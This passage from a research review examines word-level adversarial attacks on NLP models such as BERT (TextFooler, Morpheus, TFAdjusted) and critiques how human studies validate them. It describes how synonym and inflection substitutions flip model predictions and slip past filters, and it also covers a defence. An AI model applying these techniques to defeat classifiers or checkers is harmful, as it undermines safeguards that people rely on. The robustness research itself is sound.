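Another approach is to train a classifier on sentences that people have labelled as good or bad. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains example sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled as acceptable English or not. A classifier trained on it takes a sentence and returns a label or a probability. Morris and colleagues mention a related method from 2018, in which Warstadt and colleagues trained sentence encoders to distinguish real sentences from fake ones as a proxy for acceptability.

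In principle, such a classifier could catch errors for which LanguageTool has no rule, without penalising a word just because it is rare. But it is trained on example sentences from linguistics, which are unlike headlines or lower-case film reviews, so its output on those may be unreliable. Because it is a neural network, an attack could also fool it, as attacks fool similarity models. None of the eight attacks in Chiang and Lee's list of constraints uses such a classifier.

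In 2025, Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict how suspicious a text would look to readers. They collected ratings of film-review sentences, including originals and the output of four attacks, one of which misspells words. The scale ran from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). An attack can use the predicted rating as an additional constraint, and in a small experiment this produced texts that looked less suspicious.

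A score of this kind can cover misspellings, wrong endings and odd word choices together, which older filters treat separately or not at all. But its training data are noisy. Of 315 texts rated by three people each, only 43 got the same rating from all three. The score also measures how suspicious a text looks, not whether its meaning is preserved, so a natural sentence with the opposite opinion could still score well.

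Newer attacks do not necessarily have more filters, and the 2026 attack by Singh and colleagues does without even part-of-speech matching.

### When ungrammatical text is a fair test

Filtering out ungrammatical text makes sense only if such text is a poor test of a model, and Tan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is. They cite an estimate that two thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language, and many native speakers use a dialect other than Standard English. These speakers often vary the endings of words. A model that fails when an ending changes serves them worse than other users, and a strict grammar filter would remove the examples that reveal this.

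The Morpheus attack goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a text. For each one, it tries the other inflected forms with the same universal part of speech, usually fewer than five, and keeps the one that most increases the victim model's error. For example, it changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A BERT model that had correctly answered "2018" to the original question found no answer to the changed one.

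On the answerable questions in SQuAD2.0, the attack lowered BERT's F1 score from 81.2 to 57.5. Random inflections lowered it only to 74.1, so about 70 per cent of the drop came from choosing forms that lowered this particular model's score. The smaller drop from random inflections shows that BERT was also sensitive to wrong endings that no attack had selected.

To check that the altered sentences were plausible, Tan and colleagues took 130 from each of two datasets, SQuAD2.0 questions and news sentences for translation. All 260 had badly damaged a model's output. Three crowdworkers per sentence judged who could have written it and how likely it was to mean the same as the original. A separate group of native US English speakers made the same judgments.

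| Judgement | Questions, all workers | Questions, US native speakers | News, all workers | News, US native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human could have written it | 6.4% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| At least somewhat likely to mean the same | 92.8% | 84.4% | 94.1% | 89.0% |

These results support the claim that most of the sentences kept their meaning, but the test of plausibility was lenient because a sentence passed if even a beginner could have written it. The US native speakers chose "beginner" for 32 per cent of their judgements on the questions. Nearly half of the implausible sentences had "is" or "are" changed to "am" or "been". Word endings can also carry meaning, as when Morpheus changed "Fox News" to "Foxes News" in a news sentence.

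Text with wrong word endings can still be useful for training. Tan and colleagues trained SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, for one extra round on texts with randomly changed word endings, chosen in the same proportions as in successful attacks. A new attack then reduced its F1 score on answerable questions by 4.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent before the extra training. Its score on unaltered questions fell from 88.5 to 86.8.

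Whether a grammatical error makes a test unfair depends on who is supposed to have written the text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a plagiarised paper, which would need to stay grammatical while getting past a plagiarism checker. Questions typed into a search box and customer reviews can plausibly contain a learner's mistakes, but a news agency's headline is much less likely to read "Chavez Recall Voted". The correct topic of that headline has not changed, but the example reveals little about the errors a classifier will make in use if it only ever receives edited news.

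Morpheus does not measure how often second-language users would encounter a failure, even for a system that has many of them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that its errors reflect the victim model's weaknesses rather than the mistakes learners make, which makes some of its sentences unrealistic. They propose modeling learners' errors and dialect forms directly.

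## How human validation studies are designed

Automatic filters do not reliably detect changes in meaning, so researchers need human judgments to know whether an attack's output is valid. How they word the question and what they show the raters heavily affect what those judgments can establish.

### What raters are asked

Most studies use one or more of the following questions.

| Question | Texts shown | What it tests | What it can miss |
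|---|---|---|---|
| Which category does this text belong to? | one | label preservation | changed facts that leave the category alone |
| How similar are these texts? | two | general resemblance | a single word that reverses the meaning |
| Do the changes preserve the meaning? | two | meaning preservation | awkward wording |
| Is the text grammatical, or did the changes add errors? | one or two | grammar | changes in meaning |
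| Did a computer alter this text? | one | suspiciousness | changes in meaning |

The answers offered to raters also affect the results. Many sentiment studies offer only "positive" and "negative", so a rater who cannot make sense of a text has to guess, and about half of the guesses will be right. If 20 of 100 altered texts were gibberish and raters labelled the other 80 correctly, the study would report about 90 per cent agreement. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by adding a "cannot tell" option. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) uses a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, which can also show when a change weakens an opinion without reversing it, as when BAE changed "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent".

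Some studies ask raters to judge two properties with a single score. *BBAEG* (2021), an attack on biomedical classifiers, had two domain experts rate adversarial examples from 1 to 5 for "naturalness", defined as similarity in meaning to the original with the grammar preserved. Its average of 4.23 on one dataset could reflect good grammar with some lost meaning, or preserved meaning with some grammatical errors.

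### What raters see

Showing raters only the altered text, as an ordinary reader would see it, suits questions about its label and whether it looks suspicious. Raters need both versions to judge whether the meaning was preserved. They can judge grammar from the altered text alone, but they cannot tell whether the attack introduced an error or the original already contained it. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend showing both versions and asking whether the changes added errors.

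Dyrmishi and colleagues used both formats. Participants first judged ten single texts, five altered and five original, and never saw two versions of the same text in this part. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had been changed in each, and tried to identify them. Finally, they saw those four texts beside their originals and judged whether the attack had added errors and kept the meaning.

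Dyrmishi and colleagues asked two grammar questions for which "yes" has opposite meanings: "Does the text respect grammar rules?" and "Does the adversarial text introduce grammar errors?" Judging by the published figures, they appear to have counted the answers to the first question backwards. They report errors in 23.7 per cent of BERT-Attack's texts, the lowest share of the nine attacks, and in 53.8 per cent of CLARE's, the highest. But when participants saw the original and adversarial texts in pairs, BERT-Attack had the highest share of added errors and CLARE the lowest. These results would be consistent if 23.7 and 53.8 per cent were the shares of texts that participants found grammatical. The researchers instead interpret the reversal as a sign that grammar does not explain how natural a text seems, and warn against comparing the two formats because each used a different set of texts.

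Researchers who show pairs can also highlight the changed words. This stops raters from overlooking them, but it may encourage raters to treat any difference as important.

Hauser and colleagues went further and had raters judge single substitutions. Each change gets full attention this way, but the results don't directly measure whether a text with several changes is acceptable. Estimating that from single ratings requires an assumption, usually that the substitutions are independent. If they were, and 80 per cent of substitutions were acceptable, about 51 per cent (0.8³) of texts with three substitutions would be acceptable. However, readers may accept each change separately and still reject the combination.

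### How attack papers tested their own output

Dyrmishi and colleagues list the number of people who evaluated each of 15 attacks in the paper that introduced it.

| Participants | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | DeepWordBug, IGA and a faster version of the genetic attack |
| 2 | TextFooler |
| 3 | BAE, BERT-Attack, HotFlip, PSO |
| 5 or 6 | CLARE, Kuleshov, PWWS |
| 20 | the genetic attack |
| 297 | TextBugger |
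| not stated | two attacks |

TextBugger's large study assessed the naturalness of single words but not of sentences. The number of judges given for TextFooler may be too low, because Jin and colleagues report that two judges completed each task but thank three named people and "many other helpers" for the evaluation.

Jin and colleagues asked native English speakers three questions about 100 MR sentences altered to fool an LSTM and 100 SNLI examples altered to fool BERT.

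- **Grammar.** On a scale from 1 to 5, the average fell from 4.22 for the originals to 4.01 for the altered texts on MR, and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.
- **Label.** The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92 per cent of the time on MR and 85 per cent on SNLI.
- **Similarity.** The judges called each altered sentence similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), which gave averages of 0.91 and 0.86.

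The 92 per cent is hard to interpret. Some of the disagreement may arise because people do not always give the same label to the same text. But the judges saw both versions in a shuffled mix, so they may have recognised a sentence and repeated their earlier answer.

Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3 per cent of the responses matched the original sentiment. Their abstract instead reports that the volunteers gave 92.3 per cent of the examples their original label. These claims differ because the mismatched responses could come from a few reviews that everyone labelled differently, or from many that only one or two people did. The volunteers also rated 100 pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues call a small difference, although the midpoint of the scale is 2.5.

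They do not report how often the volunteers labelled unaltered reviews correctly. Jia and Liang had used this kind of baseline to separate ordinary mistakes from the attack's effect, and the studies in the next table also report it. The percentages in the table are how often raters chose the dataset's own label.

| Study | Altered texts | Originals | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvExpander* (2020) | TextFooler on QQP | 85.0% | 71.5% | 13.5 |
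| *AdvExpander* | TextFooler on IMDB | 88.0% | 84.0% | 4.0 |
| *LimeAttack* (2023) | its own attack on MR | 81.2% | 76.7% | 4.5 |

Much of the drop on QQP's question pairs came from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

Researchers presenting rival attacks tend to report worse results for TextFooler than its creators did. Garg and Ramakrishnan had three annotators label texts from three sentiment datasets. The annotators correctly labelled 90.3 to 95.7 per cent of the originals, 79.1 to 83.1 per cent of TextFooler's texts, and 84.3 to 85.2 per cent of those from the version of BAE that only replaces words. These figures are not directly comparable with Jin and colleagues' 92 per cent, which measures agreement between two sets of human labels and comes from an attack on a different model. Still, researchers presenting a new attack have an incentive to show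 that it outperforms older ones. *SSCAE* (2024) at least states that its raters were independent of its authors.

### The trouble with asking about similarity

Later studies reused Jin and colleagues' questions. *LimeAttack* follows their protocol, and *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) also scores similarity as 0, 0.5 or 1 and reports a score of 0.92 for IMDB reviews.

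Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the few that differ change the meaning. For this reason, they argue that the ready-made form on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website where many researchers hire raters, makes synonym attacks look better than they are. The form asks raters to score sentence pairs from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues instead put the passages side by side, highlighted the differing characters, and asked raters how much they agreed that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning".

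Hauser and colleagues add that the problem is worse for longer texts. They say paid workers are unlikely to search for the few words that differ when asked whether two long documents are similar, so they consider it critical to show raters the changed passages.

Neither group tested its explanation by asking both questions about the same texts. Their evidence is the difference in results between studies. Jin and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler 0.91 out of 1 for similarity on MR, while Morris and colleagues' raters were on average only slightly above neutral about whether its changes preserved meaning. But the attacks had targeted different models, and the studies used different scales and raters, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap. Asking about similarity does not always produce high scores either, since Alzantot and colleagues' average was middling.

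### The guidelines in *Elephant in the Room*

Xu and colleagues assess attacks on four criteria: whether they fool the model, whether the altered text is similar to the original, whether it is fluent, and whether it keeps its label. They score the first three automatically but maintain that only people can judge whether the text keeps its label. Their raters answer three questions.

1. Is the altered text a good paraphrase of the original? (yes, somewhat, no)
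2. How natural does it read? (natural, somewhat natural, very unnatural)
3. What is its sentiment? (positive, negative, cannot tell)

Raters see the original text only for the first question. They must score at least 80 per cent on a ten-question quiz, and every later page of ten questions includes one whose answer the researchers already know. Fifty unaltered texts serve as a baseline for the second and third questions.

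Xu and colleagues compared the quality of the texts produced by six attacks. For a fair comparison, they tuned each attack to reduce the victim model's accuracy to roughly the same level. FGM, FGVM and DeepFool, which add noise to word vectors and substitute the nearest real words, mostly produced incoherent text. When the attacks had cut an LSTM's accuracy on short Yelp reviews from 96.8 per cent to between 72 and 78 per cent, these three scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the original. TYC, which also moves word vectors but replaces words one at a time, scored 41. HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose replacements, scored 80, and TextFooler scored 89.

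An acceptability classifier based on BERT rated FGVM's word salad as very acceptable, so Xu and colleagues measured fluency with a language model instead.

People rated only the three best attacks. The table shows the results at the same level of accuracy.

| Texts | Bad paraphrase | Natural | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 72% | 86% | 6% | 7% |
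| TextFooler | 19% | 74% | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 81% | 48% | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 91% | 28% | 33% | 33% | 34% |

HotFlip's high BLEU score is therefore weak evidence that its texts kept their meaning. TextFooler's texts read as naturally as the originals, but raters saw the opposite sentiment in 21 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent of the originals. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. The problem is serious for all three attacks, though 69 per cent of TextFooler's texts kept their sentiment. With 50 texts per attack, that figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

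### Which texts to sample

Most studies show raters only texts that fooled the model, which makes sense if the aim is to find out how many of the recorded successes are valid. If an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of inputs and raters find that 80 per cent of the successful texts keep their original label, the attack has produced valid examples for 72 per cent of inputs. A stricter attack might do better, because it could keep searching after rejecting an invalid text.

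A model is more likely to change its answer when the correct label has changed, so label changes are probably more common among an attack's successful texts than in its output as a whole. This may explain an odd result in Xu and colleagues' study. When they let HotFlip change only one word, 44 per cent of its successful texts kept their sentiment, compared with 57 per cent when it could change more. When one substitution is enough to fool the model, the replaced word may often have carried the sentiment.

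### Averages and agreement between raters

An average rating can hide how many texts are bad. A mean of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 may mean that every text scored 4, or that three quarters scored 5 and a quarter scored 1. Jin and colleagues' similarity score of 0.91 could mean that 9 sentences in 100 were dissimilar, or that 18 were ambiguous and none dissimilar. To show how many examples are valid, a study should therefore report the share of texts that meet a stated minimum score.

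How a study combines raters' labels also affects the accuracy it reports. Suppose each of three raters has an independent 80 per cent chance of labelling a text correctly. Counting each response separately, as Alzantot and colleagues did, gives an expected accuracy of 80 per cent. Taking the majority label for each text, as *AdvExpander* does, gives 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 per cent.

If raters disagree widely, an average may not represent anyone's view. Jin and colleagues do not report how much their raters agreed. Morris and colleagues had ten raters judge on a five-point scale whether each pair preserved meaning. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most common answer. Random choices would have given about 3.8, so the agreement was modest. However, this measure is strict because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers.

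### How precise a sample of 100 texts is

Suppose that raters judge 90 of 100 altered texts to be label-preserving. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.03 and the margin is 0.059, giving an interval of about 84 to 96 per cent. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for shares close to 100 per cent, gives 83 to 94 per cent. Adding raters makes the verdict on each text more reliable without making the 100 texts more representative of an attack's output. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 860 texts.

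Comparisons are even less precise, because both figures are uncertain. If one attack scores 90 out of 100 and another 84, the six-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points, so the study has not established which is better. By the same calculation, with 200 texts in each group, the 13.5-point drop that *AdvExpander* found for TextFooler on QQP is clearly more than chance, but the drops of 4.0 points on IMDB and 4.5 points for LimeAttack could be due to chance.

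## Ratings of preserved meaning and the thresholds set from them

Two studies asked raters whether substitution attacks preserve meaning, and the average answers ranged from "not sure" to "disagree". Morris and colleagues had raters judge whole texts and used the ratings to set stricter constraints. Hauser and colleagues had raters judge single substitutions and calculated from the answers how many whole texts would pass.

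### Ratings of whole texts

For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 texts that had fooled the model. Ten Mechanical Turk workers rated each text on whether the changes preserved its meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both below this minimum.

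TextFooler scored 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp. The genetic attack's texts all came from IMDB, so the fairest comparison is between its 2.70 and TextFooler's 3.41. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it also checks sentence similarity. Its word threshold is looser than the genetic attack's, so that can't explain the higher score. But the two attacks also targeted different models, BERT and an LSTM, which may have required different amounts of change.

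The ratings probably contain some careless answers. Morris and colleagues accepted only workers with a good record, but they included no check questions and say they would add some in future. Hauser and colleagues included check questions, and in a trial run many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They then added a warning to the instructions that a word can fit the same context without preserving the meaning. Random answers on a five-point scale average 3, so they pull every text's average towards 3. If one answer in five were random, a text would need an average of 4.25 from the careful raters to reach 4 overall.

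### How the ratings became thresholds

Morris and colleagues set the threshold for word similarity first. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They averaged the answers for each narrow range of cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings and chose 0.9 as the minimum similarity.

With that threshold in place, they ran the attack at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the texts preserved the meaning. The raters also agreed with each other slightly more than before, with an average of 5.6 of the ten choosing the most common answer, up from 5.09.

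The word threshold has a weakness because people were asked to judge word pairs without a sentence. A high rating therefore means only that two words are usually interchangeable. For a pair like "recommend" and "urge", no one can tell whether the replacement works without seeing the context.

The sentence threshold of 0.98 is also hard to reuse, because it is unclear which encoder it applies to. Morris and colleagues write in their paper that they used a BERT sentence encoder fine-tuned for similarity, but in their code's documentation they call the threshold a USE score. If the paper is right, 0.98 cannot be compared with TextFooler's 0.878, which is a USE cosine, and a researcher who applies 0.98 to USE is using a threshold that no one has checked against ratings.

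TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends setting constraints from human ratings. The library's own version of TextFooler still accepts word similarities as low as 0.5, because it reproduces the published attack. Running it unchanged will probably produce texts like those that averaged 3.28 for preserved meaning.

### What the stricter attack could still do

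TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, with these two thresholds and a grammar checker. The table compares the two attacks on BERT. Nobody rated the texts from SNLI and MNLI.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
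| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The meaning ratings rose to about 4, though Yelp's was slightly below 4, and success rates dropped by at least 71 percentage points. TextFooler's success rates on the three review datasets match those calculated from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues published, so Morris and colleagues probably took them from there. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on MR themselves, it succeeded 91.1 per cent of the time, and the difference from the calculated rate is small compared with the drop.

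TFAdjusted's better ratings may not come only from closer synonyms. It also changed fewer words, 11.1 per cent of an MR sentence compared with 18.9 per cent, and its rated texts were a different selection, because it fooled BERT on only about one sentence in ten.

Morris and colleagues show ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them and TFAdjusted on one. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which turns a complaint into something close to praise, and "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough". In the one sentence that both attacks altered, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" and TFAdjusted changed it to "clever traits".

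Readers also found TFAdjusted's altered sentences harder to spot than TextFooler's. When shown a mix of original and altered MR sentences, they classified 69.2 per cent correctly for TextFooler and 58.8 per cent for TFAdjusted, where guessing would give 50. With TextFooler, they recognised 57 per cent of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19 per cent of the originals. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studied attacks on language models that review academic papers, also found that readers had difficulty detecting synonym substitutions, even when they knew that someone might have tampered with the text.

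To find out which constraint did the most to lower the success rate, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

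The paper gives TFAdjusted's success on MNLI as 14.8 per cent in one table and 14.3 in another. The word threshold reduced the attack's success the most on every dataset. On IMDB, the attack without it did about as well as TextFooler, even though it still had to pass the grammar checker and a sentence threshold of 0.98. This is consistent with the idea that changing a single word has little effect on the vector of a long review. Most of TFAdjusted's strictness therefore comes from the threshold that people set by looking at words without context.

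Under TFAdjusted's rules, the genetic search's lead over the greedy search on MR, 12.0 to 10.6 per cent, was small enough to be chance with 1,000 sentences. Its texts were no worse, averaging 4.11 for meaning against the greedy search's 4.06, and readers were right about them 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8. But it used an average of 4,432 queries per sentence, compared with 27 for the greedy search. Under the stricter constraints, the greedy search needed fewer queries than before because it had fewer candidates to try, while the genetic search needed more.

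Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. BERT still makes some mistakes under these constraints. It correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films". The experiment does not show how many of the texts on which TFAdjusted failed have a valid adversarial version that its thresholds excluded.

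### Retraining on the two sets of examples

If TextFooler often changes a text's meaning, training a model on its outputs with the original labels should do some harm. Morris and colleagues tested this by attacking the 9,595 training sentences of MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data, fine-tuned BERT on each copy for ten epochs (passes through the data), and repeated this with five random starting points.

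Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. This is consistent with TextFooler's examples having wrong labels, but TextFooler also contributed nine times as many examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have made a cleaner comparison.

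Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues also found no benefit with their genetic attack, but Jin and colleagues reported one with TextFooler. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between random starting points, and even between epochs of the same run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement.

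### From single substitutions to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. Five people rated each substitution within an 11-word excerpt on a seven-point scale. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24 per cent of TextFooler's substitutions and for a smaller share of the other attacks' substitutions.

Most altered texts contain several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if all of them are acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) is the share of texts with i substitutions, they estimate the share of valid texts as

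P(valid) = Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

The power assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. The next table shows how quickly it falls.

| Substitutions in the text | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Hauser and colleagues weight these shares by how many words each attack changed, and estimate that about 4 per cent of successful texts are valid for TextFooler, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2 per cent for BERT-Attack and about 1 per cent for BAE. The paper's headline claim that 96 to 99 per cent of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

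Another figure in the paper allows a rough check of the estimate for TextFooler. When TextFooler attacked the training data, 26 per cent of its Yelp texts and 11 per cent of its AG News texts differed from the original by only one or two words. If half of those had one changed word, the formula gives 4 to 5 per cent for Yelp and 2 to 3 per cent for AG News, so the published 4 per cent is arithmetically plausible. But most of that 4 per cent comes from the small minority of texts with a single changed word, so the estimate depends heavily on the quality of the substitutions in them.

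### How far to trust the 96 per cent

The substitutions in a text are unlikely to be independent, because some texts are easier to alter than others. A sentence full of common adjectives offers many more acceptable synonyms than a headline full of names. Suppose that 40 per cent of substitutions are acceptable in half of the texts and 8 per cent in the other half. The average is still 24 per cent, but 8.3 per cent of texts with two changes are valid, compared with 5.8 per cent under independence. With three changes, the share is 3.2 per cent instead of 1.4. In the extreme case, if each text's substitutions were either all acceptable or all bad, 24 per cent of the texts would be valid however many changes they had.

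Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutions are not independent, but argue that their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. One reason is that once a replacement can fool the model, every attack except PWWS picks the text most similar to the original. The last substitution therefore tends to be milder than the others, which must be worse than average. This lowers the chance that all the substitutions in a text are acceptable. If the last of three substitutions has a 40 per cent chance of being acceptable and the others 16 per cent each, all three are acceptable in 1.0 per cent of texts, compared with 1.4 per cent if each had the average chance of 24 per cent.

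However, the argument works against them for texts with one change. The only substitution in those texts is also the last, so its chance would be 40 per cent instead of 24, and these texts contribute most to the total. How much this matters is uncertain, since Xu and colleagues found that HotFlip's one-word changes preserved sentiment less often than its longer ones.

Their other reason is that readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable separately. This is reasonable but untested, and the ratings from the two studies give it little support. Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the average rating was 41 for TextFooler's single substitutions in Hauser and colleagues' study (originally 3.47) and 57 for its whole texts in Morris and colleagues' study (originally 3.28). People were, if anything, more lenient with whole texts, but this is weak evidence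 because the texts, workers and instructions differed, and careless answers may have raised the second average.

The strictest part of the calculation is the rule that one poor substitution, including one rated neutral, makes a text invalid. A review with nine fine replacements and a tenth that is slightly off counts as invalid, although a reader would take the same opinion from it. The rule also concerns meaning, so it does not directly measure how many texts kept their correct label.

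Sampling adds more uncertainty. With 100 substitutions per attack, TextFooler's 24 per cent could be anywhere from about 16 to 32. Given all of these corrections, 96 per cent is too exact an estimate, but most of TextFooler's texts probably still contain at least one substitution that people do not accept, because three quarters of the substitutions failed and most texts had more than two.

### Acceptable substitutions below the threshold

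Hauser and colleagues agree with Morris and colleagues that the usual constraints are too loose, but object to their method of choosing new ones. They argue that a threshold set at the similarity where raters agree on average that meaning is preserved discards every acceptable substitution below it. To show that such substitutions exist, they pooled the 400 substitutions that people had rated in context, grouped them by similarity in steps of 0.05, and plotted the share in each group rated at least 5, once for word similarity and once for the USE score. The share rose strongly with both measures, but raters still approved some substitutions below the proposed thresholds.

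The number of acceptable words that a strict threshold rejects depends on how many candidates fall below it. Suppose 100 candidates have a word similarity above 0.9, of which 80 are acceptable, and 400 have one between 0.7 and 0.9, of which 120 are acceptable. A threshold of 0.9 passes mostly acceptable words but rejects 120 of the 200 acceptable ones. A threshold of 0.7 passes all 200, but it also passes 300 unacceptable words instead of 20. Researchers who want each reported success to be real need the higher threshold, while those who want to know whether any valid attack exists need the lower one and people to check the output.

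TFAdjusted's thresholds probably excluded a valid adversarial example that Morris and colleagues list. TextFooler changed "this could be a passable date film" to "this could be a presentable date film", which is close to the original, and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. TFAdjusted found no way to fool the model on that sentence.

The curves alone are not enough to set a better threshold, because each group contains few of the 400 substitutions and the two scores are related. A word may do badly on one curve because of its score on the other, which is why Hauser and colleagues warn against reading exact probabilities from the curves. Chiang and Lee found that a high word threshold also favours other forms of the same word.

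Hauser and colleagues instead report BERT's vulnerability at several levels of strictness, always comparing the altered text with the original. With a minimum word similarity of 0.8 and a minimum USE cosine of 0.90, TextFooler succeeded on 7.5 per cent of AG News items and 11.1 per cent of Yelp reviews. These success rates are in the same range as TFAdjusted's, even though the thresholds are numerically lower than Morris and colleagues'. However, the datasets differ, and the encoders may too.

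### A defence that replaces words at random

Hauser and colleagues think the attacks work mainly by giving BERT words that were rare in its training data. In AG News, the words TextFooler replaced had a median of 736 occurrences in that data, and their replacements had 18. On Yelp the figures were 4,240 and 19. The replacements also tended to be more typical of other categories. In AG News, 67 per cent of the original words had their highest relative frequency in the text's own category, compared with 25 per cent of the replacements, which is the share expected by chance with four categories.

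If unfamiliar words are the problem, showing the model such words during training should help. The defence does this in two steps.

1. During training, it marks the 40 per cent of words that matter most to the model, leaving out function words, and replaces each with a random neighbour from the counter-fitted embeddings. More distant neighbours are more likely choices, with a probability proportional to 1 − cos. Three candidates with similarities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would have probabilities of 56, 33 and 11 per cent. The model trains on both versions with the same label.
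2. When classifying a text, it makes eight copies, replaces a random 40 per cent of the words in each, adds up the model's scores for the eight copies and returns the category with the highest total.

The table shows attack success rates before and after. PWWS and BERT-Attack were run with a minimum word similarity of 0.5, which TextFooler already has.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary BERT | With step 1 | With both steps |
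|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| AG News, PWWS | 16.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 33.3% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point, from 94.6 to 93.8 per cent on AG News and from 97.3 to 96.6 per cent on Yelp. The second step depends on the first, because on its own it cut accuracy on AG News to 87.9 per cent.

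The first step also took only five and a half hours of training on AG News. Generating adversarial examples throughout training took 160 hours but lowered TextFooler's success rate further, to 34.5 per cent. On Yelp the slower method did worse than random replacement, though Hauser and colleagues stopped it early. Simply adding TextFooler's examples to the training data helped on AG News but not on Yelp, where the attack's success rate rose from 90.5 to 95.1 per cent.

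The rates below 5 per cent are for an attacker who does not know about the second step. The attacks searched for texts that fool the model alone, and the defence then scrambled those texts. An attacker who could query the whole system would search for texts that still fool the model after scrambling. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult but did not try it.

Hauser and colleagues count a text as rescued when the defence restores its original label. This is a more awkward problem, because by their own estimate almost none of the attacked texts preserve their meaning, and for some of them the original label must now be wrong. Training makes this worse in principle, because the model learns to keep its answer when words with a similarity as low as 0.5 replace 40 per cent of the text. Hauser and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether the result is still a valid input. Accuracy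 on ordinary test reviews is nearly unchanged, but this does not rule out the problem, since those reviews rarely differ from one another only by a word and its opposite. A test on pairs such as "best" and "worst" would show whether the model had become less responsive to real changes of meaning.

The title *BERT is Robust!* is stronger than the paper's ratings support. The ratings show that high success rates are poor evidence of weakness, but they don't show that valid adversarial examples are rare. An attack with loose constraints stops at the first text that fools the model, without searching for one that better preserves the meaning. The figures also do not necessarily apply to attacks on newer models. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacks large language models by word substitution, and one of the three methods it compares against instructs the model itself to substitute synonyms while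 preserving the meaning. Thresholds derived from ratings of TextFooler's output against BERT may be wrong for replacements chosen that way.

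## Whether readers keep the label and notice the alteration

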